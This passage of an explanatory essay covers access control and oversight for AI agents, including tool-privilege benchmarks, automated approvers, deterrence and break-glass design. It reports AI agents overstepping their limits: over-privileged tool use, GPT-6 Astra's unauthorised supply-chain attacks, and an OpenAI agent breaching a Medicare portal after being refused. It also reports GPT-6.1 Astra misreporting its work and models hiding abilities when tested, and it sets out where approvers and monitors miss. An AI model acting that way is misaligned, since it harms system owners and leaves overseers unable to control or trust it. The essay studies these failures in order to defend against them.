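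Labels alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried their tools. In a task to publish an article, Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger Qwen model, first tried one ordinary tool and switched to a powerful one when it failed. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful tool. It called the first tool again only when it was also told to follow least privilege and retry at the same privilege level, and the second call worked.

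The table shows the results for four models. In each cell, the first figure is without help and the second is with both labels and instruction.

| Model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
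| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

The first column uses Yang and colleagues' measure, which looks too lenient compared with the second column. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 went wrong in 18% of scenarios, but it eventually used a powerful tool in 87% of scenarios, even though calling an ordinary tool again would have been enough.

The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues showed each tool's typical response time instead, over-privileged choices did not fall significantly for any model and rose for two. But the rates depend a good deal on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun.

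Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rates of over-privilege partly because it often gave up. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only about a fifth of the tasks without help. For access control, this is a good way to fail, because a person can then decide what to do. But a company that wants the work done will be tempted to choose a more persistent agent.

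### A model that did not stay within its scope

Persistence was part of the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but dropped the plan in September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

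Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to balance the two. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also did not accurately disclose what it had and had not done.

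OpenAI reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a less reassuring result in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

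In some of these runs, the model concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Even so, a model that can identify the limits of its task and still exceed them could declare a subtask accurately and then ignore it.

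GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports create a second difficulty, because a company can't reliably check an agent's declared subtask against the agent's own account of what it did. The same model writes both, so a model that exceeds its scope and misreports its work can produce two accounts that match but are both wrong. Whoever issues the access therefore has to assume that the agent may use all of it, and a reviewer needs a log that the agent didn't write.

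The press reports don't give a failure rate for GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI found the problem before release, so the case can't show how often agents in general use fail this way. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The case shows that a newer model can be worse at staying in scope than the one it replaces. A company that gives an agent more freedom because it has behaved well should therefore test it again whenever the underlying model changes.

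### When users approve nearly everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described the problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users may be approving requests out of habit, but the 93% figure doesn't prove it, because a careful user would also approve most requests if most were proper. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are improper. A user who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93%. If 200 are improper and she catches only 70 of them, she still approves 93%, including 130 improper requests.

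By August 2026 the approval rate had reached 97%. Anthropic noted that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently don't accept everything. But a user may reject a plan because she wants the program to work another way, and there is much less in a single command for her to disagree with.

A better test is to plant a request known to be bad and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

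The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session the testers let through more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands.

The testers had less at stake than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code, and they may have assumed that nothing they approved could do real harm. However, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated approver. The evidence would be more convincing if outside researchers studied developers working on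 their own projects.

Users also avoid prompts by giving permission in advance. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. A company that requires approval too often can therefore end up with the standing access that approval was meant to replace.

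### An automated approver and its errors

Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit those in its project without a check. Most other actions go to a second model, which checks whether they are dangerous and whether the user authorised them. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews the flagged actions and can allow them.

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026:

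| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' work: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 in 10,000 to 40, but it also lets more of the dangerous ones through. The 17% figure is the most relevant here because it comes from agents that went too far in real work. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

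In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" wants the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but hasn't authorised it to force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. A declared subtask raises the same problem, since a vague instruction can seem to cover almost any related request.

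In the August study, the automated approver blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. These commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to judge than an overeager action that looks like ordinary problem-solving.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

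### One request and four approvers

Suppose the shop's agent now asks to read the whole customer database for 30 minutes, because "the billing fault may affect every account". The shop could leave the decision to the support worker, the manager responsible for the database, a fixed rule or a second model.

| Approver | What the approver knows | What can mislead the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Support worker | What she asked for, and whether a wider search makes sense | Habit, a plausible explanation, and the wish to get the job done |
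| Database manager | What the records contain and who may normally read them | A one-sided summary of a task he hasn't followed |
| Fixed rule | Only the facts it checks, such as the number of customers | Wrong labels, or facts that the agent supplies itself |
| Second model | The instruction and the request, if the shop provides both | Planted text, a persuasive agent, or a vague instruction that resembles consent |

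The support worker knows better than anyone that she asked about a single customer. But she may not realise that the database also holds card details, and she wants an answer for Anna. Parkinson and colleagues expect that users will approve broad increases in access to make progress. The support worker may also lack the authority to approve the access. If the shop doesn't let her read all 40,000 records herself, she shouldn't be able to let an agent read them for her.

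The database manager has that authority and understands the risk. But he is slower to respond, and if he sees only the agent's explanation, he can't tell that the original question was about one double payment.

A fixed rule could allow the agent to read the records of up to ten customers and send larger requests to the manager, however persuasive the agent's explanation. But the agent could ask for ten customers at a time and reach all 40,000 in 4,000 requests, so the rule has to count the total for the whole task. The rule will also delay the agent when a fault does affect every account.

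A second model can handle requests that no rule covers, and it can detect that a request for "every account" doesn't match a question about Anna. But it may also share the first model's weaknesses, so Parkinson and colleagues trust an adviser based on a language model no more than they trust the agent itself.

The shop would probably do best to combine them. The rule would settle routine requests and refuse anything above the ceiling, the second model would check whether requests match the instruction, and the manager would decide on the few that are large or doubtful. If the shop's agents made 1,000 requests a day, the manager would need 50 hours to spend three minutes on each, but only half an hour if just ten reached him.

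### What the approver should see

Fewer approval prompts won't help much if each one still contains only the agent's own account. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the input to its automated approver so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, where planted instructions usually arrive. The approver still gets the user's messages and the action the agent is trying to take.

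Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the approver. Including the agent's messages and tool results made the approver worse at handling overeager actions. When the approver saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. These results favor showing the approver the user's messages but not the agent's.

For a person, the issuer can fill much of the gap from its own records. In the shop's case, the two accounts might look like this:

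| Question | The agent's account | The issuer's record |
|---|---|---|
| What is the task? | Investigate a billing fault | The support worker asked about Anna Berg's double payment |
| What will the agent get? | Billing data | Names, addresses and payments of 40,000 customers |
| Why does it need this? | The fault may affect every account | It opened an email from outside the shop two minutes ago |
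| Has it tried less? | Narrower access would not be enough | It has never asked for Anna's payments alone |

The agent's account could persuade a busy manager, and nothing in it is obviously false. With the issuer's record beside it, he can see within a few seconds that something is wrong, even if he doesn't know whether the agent made a mistake or the email misled it. The agent's reason is still useful as a claim to check, as long as the screen presents it as one.

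The issuer's record has gaps too. Anthropic points out that its approver never sees search results, so it can't tell whether an agent found a job number in one or made it up. The original instruction can also go missing from the record when an agent delegates work. The first agent's orders look like the user's to a helper agent, so any task the helper receives seems authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. An issuer should also pass along the support worker's own words with every request a helper makes.

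The manager can also grant less than the agent requested, for example by letting it read only Anna's payments for March. If they show that she clicked the payment button twice, the agent never needs the records of the other 39,999 customers.

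## Whether review and emergency override carry over to AI agents

Approvers will miss some bad requests, and they can't stop an agent from misusing a grant that its task needed. Hospitals rely on after-the-fact review to deal with such misuse by staff, and on break-the-glass access for unforeseen needs. Both depend partly on people expecting to answer for their actions, and an AI agent probably doesn't expect to.

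### What remains of the deterrence condition

The nurse leaves her neighbour's file alone when the chance of punishment (p) times the penalty (F) exceeds what she would gain (b), or p × F > b. Suppose the hospital also runs an agent that writes discharge letters and can open the same records.

The benefit b carries over in a different form. The agent has no neighbours, but its developer trained it to finish tasks, so it may open a record it shouldn't if that helps it complete a letter. Detection also carries over, since the hospital can log and check the agent's accesses just as it does the nurse's. The penalty F does not carry over, because the agent has no salary, licence or reputation to lose, and its session may have ended long before anyone reviews what it did. If F is zero, p × F is zero even when the hospital reviews every access.

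Parkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their proposal for leased budgets. An earlier design gave each employee a budget for using permissions. Running out quickly made an audit more likely, which was meant to encourage employees to spend the budget slowly. An agent "has no fear of audit", so the issuer has to enforce the budget rather than rely on it as an incentive. The paper doesn't test this assumption about how models behave.

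There is some reason to question the assumption that an AI agent behaves the same whether or not it is watched. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model may be able to tell when someone is testing it and may then hide dangerous abilities or misalignment. Such a model does respond to observation in a way, but the hospital can't rely on this response, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safe in every test it detects.

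A warning in the agent's instructions could still help, because telling agents to follow least privilege reduced their use of powerful tools in the tests described earlier. But that worked as an instruction, and an attacker can plant text that gives the agent a competing one. The hospital usually can't punish the attacker, who loses little if the hospital switches the agent off.

### Correcting the agent and deterring the company

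One reply is that review has consequences whether or not they deter the agent. Suppose a reviewer finds that the discharge agent opened 40 records of patients who were not leaving hospital. The hospital can revoke the agent's right to search for patients by name, lower the ceiling so that no discharge agent can ever hold that right, or ask the developer to retrain the model.

These measures correct the agent without deterring it. Deterrence changes what someone chooses before any misuse takes place, while correction changes what the agent can do, or tends to do, after someone has found a problem. With the nurse, a penalty may do both. With the agent, the first misuse gets through unless a restriction stops it, and so does everything that follows until the correction takes effect. If n copies of an agent each make r improper accesses a day, and correction comes after d days, the total is:

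n × r × d

If 50 copies of an agent each make two improper accesses a day, a 60-day delay before correction allows 6,000 improper accesses, and a two-day delay allows 200. Correction can only shorten the delay, whereas deterrence would lower the rate of improper access from the start.

Correction has an advantage over discipline because retraining a model can change every copy, whereas dismissing a nurse affects her colleagues only through the example it sets. But retraining may miss the cause or backfire, as training to refuse harmful requests did for one model in Yang and colleagues' tests. Revoking an access right is more dependable, but it closes only one route to misuse.

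A penalty can still deter the developer or hospital responsible for an agent, because they have money and a reputation to lose. The deterrence condition applies to them much as it does to the nurse, with b being what they save by giving the agent broad access and monitoring it lightly. A fine for the hospital doesn't make the agent more cautious, but it gives managers a reason to narrow the agent's grants.

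It is harder to decide who should bear the penalty. The hospital sets the discharge agent's ceiling, another company trained the model, and a third may run the server. Bengio and colleagues say responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, none of which can make an agent safe alone. If each expects the others to bear most of the penalty, F is small for all of them. In the same report, they say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and call for stronger incentives and accountability to get developers to use them.

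| Effect of review | What changes | When it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring the agent | The model's choices | Before any misuse | A penalty the model would act to avoid |
| Correcting the agent | Its rights, ceiling or training | After someone detects misuse | Fast detection and the right diagnosis |
| Deterring the company | How much access it gives the agent and how closely it watches | Before misuse, if the company expects a penalty | Clear liability and a real chance of discovery |

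### What makes an agent easier or harder to review

A hospital log records that a nurse opened a file but not why. An agent's log can include the user's instruction, the text the agent read, the subtask it declared for each grant and every tool call it made. A reviewer can therefore check whether an outside email came before a request.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that keeps particularly detailed records. The broker is a program that holds the credentials for changing a company's cloud systems and makes the changes on behalf of agents. When it refuses a request, it signs a record of which check failed. When it attempts a change, it signs a record of the start time, end time and result, with a digest of the system's state afterwards if one is available. The agent writes neither record, so it can't misreport what happened in them.

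Software can also review far more of an agent's work than people could. Anthropic searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for intrusions into Australian government websites and reported finding none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need more than 800 working years to review 100 million of them.

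But searching for incidents afterward can be expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 graphics processors. A company that reviews each access grant as it ends would spread out the cost and find problems much sooner.

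Agents' speed makes review harder. An agent that makes one call a second can make 1,200 during a 20-minute grant. A same-night warning was soon enough for most staff in the email trial, but an agent could copy an entire archive before then. Review is also harder because one company may run hundreds of agents at once, and each may start helpers of its own.

Shared credentials can hide which agent acted. UCLA investigators could trace Lawanda Jackson's use of a borrowed password through the workstation, but if 200 agents use one service account on the same server, investigators may have no such clue. Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity and auditability among their ten principles for managing agents, but note that some of the practices behind the principles are considerably more mature than others.

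An agent's stated reason is also weaker evidence than it may appear. The nurse can lie about why she opened a file, but she usually knows why. An agent's explanation is generated by the model like the rest of its output, and it may leave out the actual cause, such as a planted instruction or a habit from training. Reviewers can use a declared subtask to check whether an action fits the work, but not to determine what caused it.

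Machine reviewers also make mistakes, and one built on a model like Anthropic's automated approver could miss the same kinds of overeager action. Bengio and colleagues add that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to check whether the oversight works. A company should therefore have people examine the grants that the machine flagged and a random sample of those it cleared.

### A breach that took 54 days to find

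A recent case in Australia shows how long misuse can go unnoticed even when a developer has records of what its agent did. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on government documents from November to describe what followed. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

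The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the non-public material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

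The agent got round a block after the portal had refused it, so this was unauthorised access rather than a misused override. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Nobody had offered the agent access on condition of a later review, so the case can't show how an agent would use break-the-glass access, but the delay is still relevant here.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
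|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breached the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI had documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 88 |
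| 19 September | The minister's team told the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI had the evidence throughout the first 54 days, but it found the breach only after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. That hack led OpenAI to search billions of past test and training runs. Similarly, at UCLA, Jackson's accesses sat in the logs until a patient complained.

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The portal stayed online for those 29 days and five more, with a weakness that somebody else could have found.

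Services Australia learned of the intrusion through an email from OpenAI, which developed the agent that had opened its files. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches models in real time during training tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC reports that this allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. If so, the new monitoring cut the delay from months to days, but it did not prevent the hack.

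#### What the inquiry recommended

In its early advice on 12 October, the parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted the government to immediately review the protections on its own data, which makes sense because the portal's block had failed.

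The committee's final report has 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, says they include deadlines for reporting incidents and evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. The recommendations don't change the law by themselves. The government announced in November that it would create a regulator able to penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly, and it plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

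OpenAI has faced few legal consequences in Australia so far. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not started an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that reporting such a breach was at their discretion.

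A version of the deterrence condition helps to explain what the proposals would do. Let R be what a company loses by reporting a breach, p the chance that someone discovers the breach if the company hides it, and F the penalty for hiding it. A purely self-interested company reports when:

p × F > R

If outsiders would discover only 2% of hidden breaches and the penalty is $50 million, the company reports a breach only if doing so costs less than $1 million. Evaluators inside the company would raise the chance of discovery, and penalties for late reporting would raise the total penalty for a hidden breach. The committee also wants to lower the cost of reporting by preventing regulators from using certain compulsory reports of possible unauthorised activity to impose penalties, though regulators could still investigate independently.

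The protection could give a company less reason to prevent a breach, because reporting it would make punishment less likely. The government's review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would have the opposite effect by punishing a company that didn't take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. Australia would need to balance the two, because without reports it may never learn of the breaches it wants to punish.

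### Letting an agent break the glass

Suppose the hospital's system refuses the discharge agent a record, and the agent, like the nurse, can override the refusal by giving a reason. There is a case for allowing this, because an agent will sometimes have a legitimate need for access that the rules don't allow, as the Norwegian hospital staff often did. Some of these needs will arise at night, when no approver answers, and an agent that can only wait may let a small fault become serious.

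An override does little to deter an agent. A nurse who uses one has to stop, think of a reason and expect questions later, whereas an agent can write a plausible reason in a second and has no fear of being questioned. If nothing deters the agent from overriding, the hospital has in effect granted it access to everything an override can open.

Overrides could then quickly become routine. Many agents in the tool-choice tests switched to a more powerful tool after a temporary error, and an agent that does this would probably respond to a refusal by trying an override. Its log would soon be as hard to review as the Norwegian logs.

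Attackers can also invent emergencies. Suppose an agent meets five real emergencies a month, and attackers send it 20 false reports. If it uses the override for every real emergency and a tenth of the false ones, it makes seven overrides, two of them (29%) improper. If the attackers send 1,000 false reports, it makes 105 overrides, 100 of them (95%) improper. The number of emergencies in a hospital depends mostly on how many people fall ill, but attackers can send an agent as many false reports as they like.

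In He and Yu's design, the agent has neither an override nor credentials for changing live systems. It proposes a change, and a separate system checks the proposal and issues a certificate for that change alone. A broker checks the certificate again just before acting. It refuses if the request differs from the certified change, if the certificate has expired or is no longer valid, if the agent has already used it, or if conditions have changed too much since approval. Otherwise, the broker creates a short-lived credential and makes the change itself.

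The broker also refuses if it can't check whether a certificate is still valid, for example because the network has failed. This behaviour, called failing closed, keeps an attacker from exploiting the failure, but a company may urgently need repairs at such a moment. He and Yu leave these cases to people, who have separate break-glass accounts with their own sign-in, authorisation and audit.

This division seems right, because a person who breaks the glass can lose their job over it. But it works only if the agent can't get the emergency credentials and the cloud systems reject changes from anyone except the broker and the authorised people. He and Yu list malicious emergency overrides among the things an administrator might attempt, so someone still has to review each override. They tested a prototype for speed, revocation and behaviour under faults, which is evidence about the broker's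 checks but not about how well people handle the emergencies it leaves to them.

In an emergency, an agent without an override can still page the person on call, show the evidence and prepare the action for approval. If the same emergency keeps coming back, the company can write a rule for it.

### Restarting a service and disclosing a record

How long an agent should wait for approval depends on what a mistake would cost. Let h be the chance that its request is unjustified, D the harm from delay if the request is justified, and M the harm from acting if it is not. Acting at once does less expected harm than waiting when h × M < (1 − h) × D, or:

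h < D / (D + M)

Suppose a hospital's appointment website stops responding at three in the morning, and an agent asks to restart it. The engineer on call needs 30 minutes to respond, and each minute offline costs $100, so D is $3,000. An unnecessary restart would take the site down for two minutes, so M is $200. Restarting the site immediately is better if h is below 3,000/3,200, or about 94%.

The hospital can handle this without break-the-glass access by writing a rule in advance that lets the agent restart that one service, at most once an hour, if a separate monitoring program confirms that the service is down. The monitoring program prevents a planted message from triggering a restart, and the hourly limit prevents an agent from keeping the site offline by restarting the service repeatedly. A broker like He and Yu's would also stop an agent that got permission to restart the service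 and then tried to shut down the database. The engineer can review the restart in the morning.

The rule is safe only if a restart is reversible. If a restart would destroy unsaved bookings, M is much higher than $200. Someone should test this before giving the agent the right.

Suppose the hospital's records agent receives an email at the same hour from someone who says that a patient is unconscious in an emergency department abroad and asks for her full record at once. Delay could kill her if the email is true, but if it is false, the agent would be sending her diagnoses to a stranger. The formula is little help because the hospital can't estimate h when the sender may have designed the email to look genuine. A reviewer might identify the fraud the next day, but couldn't get the record back.

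A person should therefore approve the disclosure before anything leaves the hospital. The agent can reduce the delay by finding the record, preparing a summary of the patient's allergies and current medicines, and paging the doctor on duty. The doctor then calls the emergency department, using a number from a public directory, not the one in the email. If the department confirms the story, she releases only the summary. This check delays the patient's treatment by one phone call.

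The agent may be able to open the record before the doctor answers. If its session cannot send information out, and the hospital deletes the context and any saved copies afterwards, opening the record by mistake need not reveal the patient's information to anyone. The approval has to come before the agent gets any way to send the record out.

In a medical emergency, the clinician treating the patient is also usually better placed than the agent to override a refusal. If the two hospitals share a record system, she can break the glass under her own name and explain her decision to a reviewer later.
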